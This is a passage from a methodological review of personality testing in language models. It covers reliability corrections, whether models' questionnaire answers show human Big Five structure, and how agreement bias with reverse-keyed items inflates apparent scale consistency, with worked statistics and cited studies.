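Doubling the runs to ten would raise the coefficient only to 0.38, whereas doubling the formats to ten would raise it to 0.52. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. A study with one format and one run, like many personality studies, would have a coefficient of 0.05.

Hung's formats gave similar results only when they were closely related. Choosing between two outcomes and predicting that same choice gave almost identical results (*r* = 0.99), but the choices were uncorrelated with one of the two point-collecting formats (0.01) and had a weak negative correlation with the other (−0.29). Hung cannot fully rule out that he scored that last format in the wrong direction. The estimates come from five models because three others, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers.

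Five models are very few for this kind of analysis. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how well a safety ranking of five models carries over to other benchmarks and to other software built around the models. The coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the ranking carries over.

Averaging also cannot remove the effect of a condition that never varies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, from error due to items, prompt variants and repeats, which shrinks as a researcher adds more of them. If the same biased judge scores every reply, adding replies makes the result more precise but does not reduce the bias.

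### Turning text into trait scores

Researchers have four main ways to get a trait score from text, and each tends to go wrong differently.

Human raters disagree with each other, so a study needs several raters per reply. They also let one impression influence their other ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske cite an early case in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. A rater who likes a fluent, well-organised reply may mark it as both conscientious and kind.

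An LLM judge does the same work at much lower cost, so researchers can score thousands of replies. Its errors are harder to average out, because several judges may share them. For this reason, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses human ratings as the main standard and does not let judges rate models from their own developer. If a judge and the models it rates have learned the same idea of a caring answer, the judge may give full marks to a reply just for using the right phrases.

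A program can score a trait by counting the words in a text that appear on a list, such as "sorry" and "thanks" for agreeableness, and dividing by the text's length. The same text always gets the same score, but the program ignores context, so "I would never shout at her" counts as a use of "shout". *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared profiles from SEANCE, which uses word lists, with profiles from LangExtract, which uses a language model to extract information. Scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. The paper attributes this to the tools producing different absolute values, but that alone would not lower a correlation, so the two tools were hardly measuring the same thing.

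A researcher with access to a model's probabilities doesn't need the model to generate text. They can write a warm reply and a cold reply to the housemate, then check which one the model assigns a higher probability. This requires no rater, but the model might never write either reply. Length also affects the comparison, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. If every word has a probability of 0.5, a ten-word reply is about a thousand times more probable than a twenty-word one, however kind the longer reply is. Researchers can correct for length, but they still choose the wording themselves.

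### Correcting for unreliable scores

Noise in either score lowers the correlation between them. Charles Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

In the invented matrix, the agreeableness scores have an observed correlation of 0.20 and reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.45. The corrected correlation is 0.20 / √(0.95 × 0.45) = 0.20 / 0.654, or about 0.31. Even if the two methods measured exactly the same thing, the observed correlation would be expected to reach only about 0.65. Comparing 0.20 with 1 therefore overstates the disagreement between questionnaire and text.

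The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates it uses. Suppose a researcher has Model M answer the housemate vignette ten times, and the ratings are nearly identical. The reliability across runs may be 0.95, but if Model M would react differently to a rude email, the reliability across situations is far lower. Using 0.95 would leave most of the noise uncorrected. The appropriate reliability is the one measured across whatever the researcher wants to generalise over, which for a trait includes situations.

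Correcting for noise also does not remove method variance, which is systematic. In the matrix, the correction raises the correlation between the two questionnaire scores from 0.60 to 0.64, and the two correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method only to 0.08 and 0.13, so the questionnaire's method variance is as visible as before.

### Few models, and models that are alike

Suppose the correlation of 0.20 comes from 25 models. To find the 95% interval, an analyst transforms *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 3), adds and subtracts 1.96 standard deviations, and transforms back, which gives about −0.21 to 0.55. Dividing both ends by 0.654 to correct for unreliability gives −0.32 to 0.84, and that still treats the reliabilities as known exactly. The correction therefore increases the estimate without making it more certain.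 An observed correlation of 0.20 would need about 97 independent models for its interval to exclude zero, and more in practice because many models share a base model or training data.

A study can also find a low correlation because its models hardly differ, a problem statisticians call range restriction. Reliability is true variance divided by total variance. If the true variance of a text score is 1 and the error variance is 0.5, reliability is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Suppose post-training has made all assistants similarly polite, so the true variance falls to 0.1. The error variance is still 0.5, so reliability drops to 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. Even a perfect questionnaire would then have an expected correlation of at most 0.41 with the text score, down from 0.82.

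Using the 0.67 from a study of people to correct a correlation across assistants would correct it far too little. Persona prompts, by contrast, can make the true variance large. If one prompt asks for a saint and another for a bully, the correlation between questionnaire and text will probably be much higher than among assistants with their default manner.

### How well do people's questionnaires do?

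People's self-reports also predict their behaviour imperfectly, and a fair test of language models has to account for this. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that questionnaire scores rarely correlated above about 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation. His book started the person-situation debate, over whether behaviour depends mainly on lasting traits or on circumstances. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a paper on when models' self-reports predict their behaviour, cites it and several later works from the debate.

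Defenders of traits replied that a single act is a very unreliable measure, much like a one-item questionnaire. If helpfulness in one situation correlates at 0.15 with helpfulness in another, the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives an average over 20 situations a reliability of 20 × 0.15 / (1 + 19 × 0.15), or 0.78. A questionnaire that correlates at 0.25 with a single act would then correlate at about 0.57 with the average. So Mischel's low correlations are compatible with real traits, provided that the claim is about how someone behaves in general, though a questionnaire would still be a poor guide to what they will do on any one occasion.

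Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that people differ consistently in how they respond to particular kinds of situation. Someone may be patient with children and short with colleagues for decades, and an average over both would not show this. A model could likewise be blunt about code and gentle with the bereaved. Researchers who test for a general trait should use many situations but also report the results for each.

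Another benchmark is how well people's self-ratings agree with ratings by others who know them. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compared the two kinds of rating in four European samples. The average correlation across thirty narrow traits ranged from 0.32 in the German sample to 0.47 in the Estonian one. Agreement was highest for assertiveness, at 0.56, presumably because it is easy to observe.

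*The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* shows how much correlations for the same trait fall when the method changes. People's BFI-2 scores for extraversion correlated at 0.83 with their own answers to the older BFI, but at 0.53 with ratings from colleagues. For agreeableness, the figures were 0.72 and 0.38. Unlike in the invented matrix, the traits were clearly distinct. Extraversion on the BFI-2 correlated at only 0.05 with self-reported agreeableness and at −0.02 with colleagues' ratings of agreeableness.

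The most relevant benchmark is how well people's self-reports agree with scores based on what they say or write. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated users' Big Five traits from their Facebook posts, and the estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.29 on average. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had 108 people record a one-minute diary each day for two or three weeks. Six language models rated the transcripts for signs of psychological problems such as detachment and disinhibition. The models' average ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.42 for differences between people and at 0.28 for one person's changes from day to day.

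Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, used language models to score the Big Five from diaries and recorded streams of thought. The models' scores agreed with self-reports at least as closely as ratings by people who know the person usually do, and agreement was highest when the researchers averaged seven models' scores. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* says AI often matches people's self-ratings better than friends or family do, but also acknowledges that the study did not test AI against friends' and family's judgements. The comparison was with figures from earlier research on other people.

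Other studies found weaker results for judges given only a prompt. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini score interviews with 518 adults and found that its scores agreed weakly and inconsistently with self-reports. When they trained GPT-4.1 mini on some participants' questionnaire scores and tested it on the remaining participants, agreement for conscientiousness reached 0.72 in the best run. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that untrained judges performed worst.

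Part of the gap may come from the comparison score, since Zhu and colleagues used a questionnaire with only two items per trait. The trained judge may also have had an advantage because the participants included firefighters, students and patients with multiple sclerosis, who answered different questions, so it could have learned which group tends to score high. Researchers should also be wary of using a judge trained on self-reports to check self-reports. It learns whatever in the text goes with a high questionnaire score, so the two methods are no longer independent in Campbell and Fiske's sense.

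In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) come closest to the comparison researchers want to make for models, because they asked questions instead of collecting existing text. Thirty-three people had 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example about the last time someone asked them for a favour, and then filled in a 50-item questionnaire. A separate language model scored the transcripts, and its scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness.

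With 33 people, the interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness and from 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion, so the order of the traits could easily be due to chance. Average scores differed significantly between the methods for agreeableness and extraversion. Matšenas and colleagues call the other three traits statistically equivalent but concede that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Conscientiousness also had a problem with discriminant validity, because its conversation score grouped with extraversion in a cluster analysis rather than with its questionnaire score.

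Most of these human correlations fall between about 0.3 and 0.6, so a correlation of 0.35 between models' questionnaire answers and their text would be no worse than what psychologists often find in people. A correlation near zero would be worse, provided the models differed enough from one another and the text scores were reliable. The correlation of 0.20 from 25 models would be too imprecise to show whether models match the human results, because its interval includes both zero and most of the human range.

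Even this benchmark may be too demanding for some kinds of text. *From direct scoring to cue integration* cautions that diaries, interviews and social media posts are not interchangeable, because each invites people to reveal different things. An assistant explaining a tax form, unlike a person keeping a diary, is not talking about itself. If its advice does not match its self-report, researchers should judge the mismatch by how well a human adviser's letters to clients reveal the adviser's personality.

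## Do models' answers show the trait structure found in people?

Model M's agreeableness score is the average of twelve items. It is useful only if those items measure one thing in models and that thing differs from extraversion. This requirement is the configural level of invariance, the lowest of the four, and most studies have found that models' answers don't meet it. The main exceptions are recent models that answer as a described person; their answers often sort into the five traits.

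### Persona prompts as respondents

In 2023 Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which developers have since replaced. They first gave each model, without a persona, a 50-item Big Five questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool and compared its answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. The models tended to agree with both the items that describe an extravert and those that describe an introvert.

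The researchers calculated an agree bias, which is the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average on reverse-keyed items after reverse-scoring. If a model's answers average 4.0 on the forward-keyed items and 3.5 on the reverse-keyed ones, it leans towards agreeing with both. Reverse-scoring turns the 3.5 into 2.5, so the agree bias is 1.5. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had a bias of about 1.5, which is very rare in people, whose average is close to zero. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, which is higher than 89% of people's but within the normal human range.

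The same team then gave the BFI-2 to each model with 100 persona prompts, such as one describing a vegan who works in marketing and does yoga every day. They extracted five components from the answers with a method closely related to exploratory factor analysis. People's answers show the intended simple structure, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items loading in opposite directions. No model's answers showed this structure, although GPT-4's partly separated the forward-keyed items from the reverse-keyed ones.

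Confirmatory factor analysis gave the following results when the models could see their earlier answers. The last three columns are CFI values, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | One factor per trait | Three facets per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 personas | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 personas | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
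| GPT-4 personas | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

When the researchers analysed each trait separately, GPT-4's characters fitted the human model about as well as people do. They fitted it less well than people do when the researchers analysed all five traits together. The five-trait comparison is rough, because the human value of 0.71 comes from the 50-item questionnaire and not the BFI-2. Fit indices also tend to be worse when a sample is small for the number of items, and 100 personas is a small sample for 60 items.

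The facet column deserves little weight. A statistical model with three freely correlated facets should fit at least nearly as well as one with a single factor, so GPT-4's drop from 0.78 to 0.55 suggests an extra restriction or a failed estimation. The alpha column is also misleading. Llama 2 had the highest alpha and the worst fit, so its answers correlated strongly, but not in the pattern that the five traits predict.

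In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) asked whether the type of persona matters. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the BFI-44 and eight scales for related characteristics such as anger, and collected separate sets of answers for two types of persona. The 150 generic personas each consisted of four or five random sentences about someone's life. The 1,000 demographic personas listed the age, sex, occupation, income and similar details of real participants in a BBC survey.

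GPT-4 did best with the generic personas. Its alphas were at least 0.70 on every scale, and its loadings were similar to people's on every trait except neuroticism, where all but one were below 0.40. But its traits correlated much more strongly with each other than people's do. Its incremental fit index, a measure similar to CFI, was 0.64, compared with 0.75 for people. Serapio-García and colleagues had reported better results for Google's PaLM models with the same kind of persona.

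With demographic personas, the software could not fit the five-trait model to GPT-4's answers, probably because the traits overlapped too much. Only a few of the 13 scales and subscales reached an alpha of 0.70 with either model. Petrov and colleagues point out that demographics are only weakly related to personality. A persona described only as a 52-year-old accountant with two children gives a model little basis for answering as someone anxious or calm.

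GPT-3.5's answers for the demographic personas had an RMSEA of 0.06, the same as the human value, even though most of its loadings were below 0.50. Weak loadings can make a model appear to fit well, which psychometricians call the reliability paradox. Two items that each load 0.3 on a trait should correlate at only 0.09, so even a wrong model's predictions will be close to the observed correlations. The expected correlation rises to 0.64 when both items load 0.8, which leaves room for larger errors. The incremental fit index is less vulnerable to this problem, and it was only 0.57.

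Both teams fitted the human model to each set of answers separately and compared the results. Neither ran a multi-group test, so Sühr and colleagues base their conclusion that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between people and models on the human factor pattern not holding in the models' answers.

### Formal tests on simulated people

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports a formal test of invariance between people and models. A digital twin is a model with a persona prompt that contains one real person's data and an instruction to answer as that person. Four models (DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b) answered the BFI-44 as twins of people from a dataset of 2,058 Americans. The seven kinds of prompt ranged from demographics alone to a rich set of the person's other answers.

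Their test uses a network instead of factors. Each item is a point, and the link between two items shows how strongly their answers correlate when the other items are held constant. Items with strong links form communities, which should match the five traits. Configural invariance requires the same communities in people and twins. An item's network loading is the total strength of its links within its community, and metric invariance requires each item's loading to be the same in both groups, apart from chance differences. The researchers checked this by shuffling the labels "person" and "twin".

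Gemma's answers formed the five expected communities of items with all seven kinds of prompt, gpt-oss-120b's with four, DeepSeek's with three and Qwen's with one. In total, 15 of the 28 comparisons passed fully at the configural level. Most of the others passed in part after the researchers removed items that were unstable or in the wrong community.

Gemma passed even when the prompt gave only demographics, although GPT-4 had failed with that kind of prompt two years earlier. Newer models may be better at this, but the procedure also differed. Petrov and colleagues sent every item in a separate request, while Zhang and Ma put the items together in one prompt, which makes it easier to stay consistent. In Sühr and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5's single-factor CFI was 0.51 when it was given one item at a time and 0.74 when it was also given its earlier answers.

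No comparison on the BFI-44 showed metric invariance. More than half of the items had different loadings in people and twins, and the twins' loadings were often stronger. This may be because a model portraying a sociable person gives sociable answers to every item, whereas a real person might love parties but hate speaking up in meetings.

Zhang and Ma got a better result with another Big Five questionnaire, the 60-item NEO-FFI, and 702 people. Fewer than half of the items had different loadings, which they count as partial metric invariance. But people's answers to this questionnaire did not sort cleanly into five traits, so they were a weaker benchmark. The sample was also smaller, which makes it harder to detect that an item differs.

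They did not test intercepts. The twins' answers varied much less than people's, and Zhang and Ma argue that this alone would make scalar invariance very hard to achieve. Whether it would depends on why the answers vary less. If the twins differ less only in the trait itself, each item can keep the same regression line, since a multi-group analysis allows one group to vary less than another. If the model pulls every answer halfway towards the midpoint of 3, the line changes. An item with an intercept of 3.8 and a loading of 0.8 in people would then have an intercept of 3.4 and a loading of 0.4 in twins. The network test uses correlations, so it would miss this change. A pass at its metric level would therefore be weaker evidence than a pass in a factor analysis.

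*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports a clearer case of equal loadings, though it compares simulated men with simulated women instead of models with people. In its multi-group factor analysis, CFI was 0.954 for the shared pattern, 0.953 with equal loadings and 0.932 with equal intercepts. The first drop, 0.001, is within all three limits that researchers commonly use, and the second, 0.021, exceeds all three. So the loadings were equal, but a difference between the average scores of simulated men and women could not be taken at face value. Language models produced both groups' answers, so equal loadings are less surprising here than they would be between a model and people.

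Wang (2025) also got a favourable result in *Exploring the Psychometric Validity of AI-Generated Student Responses*. GPT-4o answered the Academic Motivation Scale as 2,000 invented students, and factor analysis recovered the scale's published structure. This supports configural invariance for a motivation questionnaire, but motivation may be easier to simulate than five separate personality traits.

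Some favourable results may be less impressive than they look. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as stand-ins for Lithuanian employees and compared their loadings with people's using Tucker's congruence coefficient. On a scale of engagement at work, 10 of the models did no better than chance, even where the coefficient passed the usual threshold of 0.85. The paper estimated chance by shuffling the items. When all the items on a scale load fairly well, almost any set of positive loadings will give a high coefficient. For example, if three items load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model, the coefficient is 0.97 even though the order is reversed.

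### Repeated answers as respondents

*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) used no personas and treated each run of a model as a respondent. It compared 401 runs each from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, at randomly chosen temperatures between 0 and 1, with 365 people in the UK. The questionnaires were the HEXACO-60, which measures honesty-humility and five traits that broadly resemble the Big Five, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which covers psychopathy, entitlement and cruelty.

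The published six-trait model of the HEXACO-60 fitted people's answers only moderately, with a CFI of 0.75 and an RMSEA of 0.07. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the software returned impossible correlations above 1 between traits, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so the researchers could not analyse its answers at all. The other two models' answers on the dark-trait scale shared too little variation to justify looking for factors.

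Peereboom and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis of the HEXACO-60 and found factors that made little sense. In both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits, so it reflected the direction of the wording more than any trait. They then collected 401 more runs from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures and still found no sensible structure. Because the expected structure did not appear, they did not run a multi-group test.

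GPT-3.5 Turbo's average scores for sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage were higher than people's, which might alarm a safety assessor who looked only at averages. However, its runs with higher cruelty scores also tended to have higher honesty-humility scores (a correlation of 0.40), whereas the correlation in people was negative, as expected (−0.33). GPT-4's correlation of −0.22 looks fairly similar to the human one, but its answers had no usable factor structure either.

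This design is the least able of the three to reveal a trait, because repeated runs of one model differ only by chance. Peereboom and colleagues accept that factor analysis cannot work if a model is like an individual, but they argue that the dark traits should still correlate negatively with honesty-humility in that case. However, variation within one individual doesn't have to follow the pattern found between people, so the positive correlation in GPT-3.5 Turbo is odd but not decisive.

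### Different models as respondents

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) used 244 models from 49 families as respondents in *Personality Without Persons?*, the kind of study a buyer of assistants needs.

The researchers first checked the content validity of five Big Five inventories, meaning whether the items are relevant to the trait in the respondents being tested. The original human items did not reach a sufficient standard, but items adapted for language models could reach it. They then gave the best inventory to all the models.

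Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, but they are not necessarily random. If nearly all models score close to 5 on agreeableness and close to 1 on neuroticism, the gap between the two traits adds so much variance to the pooled scores that real differences between models make up only a small share. Even so, small differences are a problem for a buyer, because a modest change in wording could easily reverse a ranking.

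The models' answers also did not show five distinct traits. Four of the five correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, whereas people's traits are largely separate. Two traits that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance, so ranking models by one gives almost the same order as ranking them by the other. The scores would therefore be of little help to a buyer looking for an assistant that is orderly but cold.

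The most likely common element is social desirability, a tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that post-training moved scores towards the desirable end. Earlier results are consistent with this. Petrov and colleagues gave two models demographic personas, and both leaned towards the desirable answer on all five traits. All three models that Peereboom and colleagues tested scored higher than people on extraversion, agreeableness and openness.

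If each of the four trait scores loaded 0.96 on a single desirability factor, any two of them would correlate at 0.92, and only about 8% of the variance in each score would be left for trait-specific differences and noise. A conscientiousness score would then mainly measure how strongly a model favours desirable answers.

The merging could also come partly from the choice of models. In a sample that is half base models and half assistants, traits that are unrelated within each half will correlate at 0.5 overall if the assistants score two standard deviations higher on every desirable trait. A correlation of 0.92 would require a gap of almost seven standard deviations, so mixing the two kinds is unlikely to be the full explanation. Weak models could add to the effect. A model that answers almost at random scores near the midpoint on every trait, while one that follows the questionnaire well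 may score near the desirable end, so the merged factor might partly reflect how well a model handles questionnaires. Repeating the analysis on capable assistants alone would test both possibilities.

### What does a failed structure mean?

Factor analysis cannot show that language models have no personality traits, because it describes only how respondents differ from each other. If every assistant were equally patient with users, patience would be a lasting feature of each one, but factor analysis would not find it. Some evidence that models lack traits comes from *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), which compared models' answers to personality tests with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them.

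The questionnaire might also measure something real that is not one of the Big Five. The 244-model study fits this reading best, because its correlations of 0.92 require a strong common cause. This could be a stable difference in how strongly models favour desirable answers, and it would be a mistake to report it as both agreeableness and conscientiousness. Llama 2's high alphas and poor fit in 2023 suggest something similar, although the respondents in that case were characters played by one model.

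The most mundane explanation is that the answers vary too little, and this clearly accounts for some of the failures, such as GPT-4 Turbo's constant answers. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* gave the BFI-44 to 11 models. When only the test settings varied, the average alpha for agreeableness was 0.61, and GPT-4o Mini had alphas near zero because its answers hardly changed. When personas varied, the average for agreeableness rose to 0.79, the same as in people.

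But low variation does not easily explain why the traits merge. Restricting the range of scores normally weakens correlations, so it should make a scale's items correlate less with each other, not merge the scale with three others. Post-training could still have caused both the low variation and the merged traits if it removed most of the trait-specific differences between models and left them differing mainly in how desirable their answers are.

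When personas are added, the test also measures the characters a model plays rather than the model itself. When Gemma's twins reproduce the five traits from demographics alone, the structure must come largely from what Gemma has learned about people. This result does not show that extraversion is a sensible way to compare Gemma itself with Qwen.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that factor fit and invariance are not informative about a model's ability to simulate personality, because human groups from different cultures often fail the same tests. People's answers did miss the usual cut-offs in three of the studies above. But the objection has less force when researchers compare models with people on the same questionnaire. People's answers to the HEXACO-60 gave a mediocre but interpretable factor solution, while GPT-4's gave none.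 And when two human groups fail an invariance test, psychologists treat the failure as relevant and stop comparing the groups' average scores until they have found out which items are responsible.

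## Do reverse-worded items give the same profile?

When a questionnaire fails to show the expected traits, the reverse-keyed items are an obvious thing to check. Sühr and colleagues measured a bias toward agreeing, and Peereboom and colleagues found a factor of reverse-keyed items. Both results suggest that models respond partly to the answer scale and not only to what the item says. Meyer and colleagues concluded from their measurements that most of the difference between models comes from this tendency.

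### Separating trait from bias

They describe each answer with a simple equation:

x*ᵢⱼ* = m + k*ⱼ*(θ*ᵢ* − m) + b*ᵢ* + ε*ᵢⱼ*

Here x is the answer that respondent *i* gives to item *j*, before any reverse-scoring. The midpoint of the scale is m, the respondent's trait level is θ, the response bias is b, and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. High neuroticism therefore raises the answer to "Worry about things" and lowers the answer to "Remain calm under pressure", while a positive bias raises both. This is a simplified common factor model, in which every item depends equally strongly on the trait.

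Noise largely averages out over many items. A respondent's mean answer to the forward-keyed items (F) and mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed items (R) are then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b.

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m.

A hypothetical Model P averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its answers tend to agree both with items about worrying and with items about staying calm. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, close to the midpoint, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = +1.0.

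A tester who used only the forward-keyed items would score Model P at 4.2 and describe it as anxious. Another tester, using only the reverse-keyed items, would recode the 3.8 as 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and describe the model as calm. The two scores differ by 2.0, which is twice the bias.

A questionnaire with similar numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items mostly avoids this. The 300-item IPIP-NEO has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed neuroticism items, so Model P's ordinary score would be 3.3, only 0.1 above its trait estimate. If Model P answered the same way on a scale with eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones, like the openness scale of the BFI-44, it would score 3.8.

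The equations also predict how F and R should be related across respondents. Since m is the same for everyone,

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = σ²(b) − σ²(θ).

The two terms that involve both θ and b cancel, so the covariance is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. It is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who agree more with "Worry about things" will agree less with "Remain calm under pressure". It is positive if they differ mainly in bias, because those who agree more with one item will also agree more with the other.

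Meyer and colleagues assume that trait and bias are unrelated. F and R then have the same variance, σ²(b) + σ²(θ), and their correlation is

ρ = [σ²(b) − σ²(θ)] / [σ²(b) + σ²(θ)].

Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

bias share = σ²(b) / [σ²(b) + σ²(θ)] = (1 + ρ)/2.

A correlation of −1 means respondents differ only in the trait, 0 means trait and bias contribute equally, and +1 means respondents differ only in bias.

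### What the test found in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models. Of these, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The comparison group was 20,993 people from Johnson's archive. This table gives the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed means, before reverse-scoring:

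| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The correlations have opposite signs in models and people on every trait. They correspond to a bias share of 81 to 90% in models and 9 to 16% in people. Five models gave the same number to every item, which is the most extreme bias possible. Without them, the models' share is still about 78 to 87%.

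Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlations between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits, and none was statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation must be about 0.29 or stronger to be significant, so a moderate benefit of model size is still possible.

The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about double on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues still place even the most capable models outside the human range, because they also compare each model with the human average, which is less biased. They argue that averaging removes noise from the human figure, but it also lets people who tend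 to agree and people who tend to disagree cancel each other out, which does not happen for a single model. The comparison with the median person seems fairer, and the best models do reasonably well on some traits by that measure.

### Why one-sided scales look reliable

The same models also completed 24 measures of risk preference, which Frey and colleagues had earlier given to 1,507 people. These included questionnaires and choices between gambles. A gambling task can be balanced like a questionnaire, by making option B the risky choice in some problems and option A in others. A model that consistently chooses the risky option will then switch between labels, whereas one biased towards B will keep choosing B.

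Meyer and colleagues call this kind of balance "response orthogonality", the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. Across the 24 risk measures and the five IPIP-NEO scales, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the apparent consistency of the models' answers. On scales with no or almost no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, values that test developers would normally take as a sign of a good scale. On balanced scales, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one of the tasks.

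A four-item scale shows why bias produces this pattern. Suppose models differ only in bias, and every pair of raw answers correlates at 0.6. If all four items are forward-keyed, the average correlation is 0.6. If two are reverse-keyed, reverse-scoring changes the correlation to −0.6 for the four pairs that mix forward- and reverse-keyed items and leaves the other two pairs at 0.6. The average is then (2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.6)/6 = −0.2. If models differed only in the trait, reverse-scoring would make all six correlations positive.

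People's answers also became less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, but the correlation was much weaker (−0.41). Psychologists have long suspected that reverse-keyed items measure a trait slightly less well than forward-keyed ones. On balanced scales, people's answers were still clearly consistent, unlike the models'.

The correlation of −0.95 is probably less certain than its narrow interval (−0.98 to −0.90) implies. The 29 measures come from only ten questionnaires and three tasks, and many are sections of the same questionnaire. In one of the tasks, the position of the risky option coincided with whether the gamble involved gains or losses.

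How the open models were questioned made little difference to the correlation. Meyer and colleagues varied whether a model saw the preceding items, whether they used its written answer or its probabilities, and whether the answer options appeared in the usual or reverse order. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 across ten combinations of these settings, and it was nearly the same for small and large models.

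They also checked whether models misunderstand the word "not", which is common in reverse-keyed items. Excluding reverse-keyed IPIP-NEO items that contain negation changed the correlations between forward and reverse means by −0.03 to +0.08. An impulsivity questionnaire with explicit negation in only one of its 30 items also followed the general pattern.

### How far does the conclusion reach?

The 84% bias share on neuroticism applies to the differences between models, not to any one model's score. Like factor analysis, it cannot detect a trait that all the models have to the same degree. In this sample, however, the models' estimated trait levels were mostly near the midpoint, so there was little sign of a strong shared profile.

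Half of the open models have 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, far below the size of leading commercial assistants, so the sample may not suit a buyer's question. The ten proprietary models also showed positive correlations between forward and reverse means, but weaker ones. With ten models, even a correlation of +0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.31 to +0.82. This interval excludes the correlations of around −0.7 seen in people, but it includes zero, so it doesn't show that bias outweighs trait in these models. Meyer and colleagues treat the results for this group as descriptive.

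The assumption that trait and bias are unrelated may also be wrong. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) introduces a questionnaire written for language models, with pairs of opposite statements to detect models that agree with both. Its index of this tendency correlated at 0.44 to 0.64 with one of the two main scales. A correlation between trait and bias would not change the sign of the covariance between F and R, because the terms that involve both θ and b cancel. It would change the estimated bias share only slightly. At a correlation of 0.64, the observed +0.68 for neuroticism would imply a share of about 79% instead of 84%.

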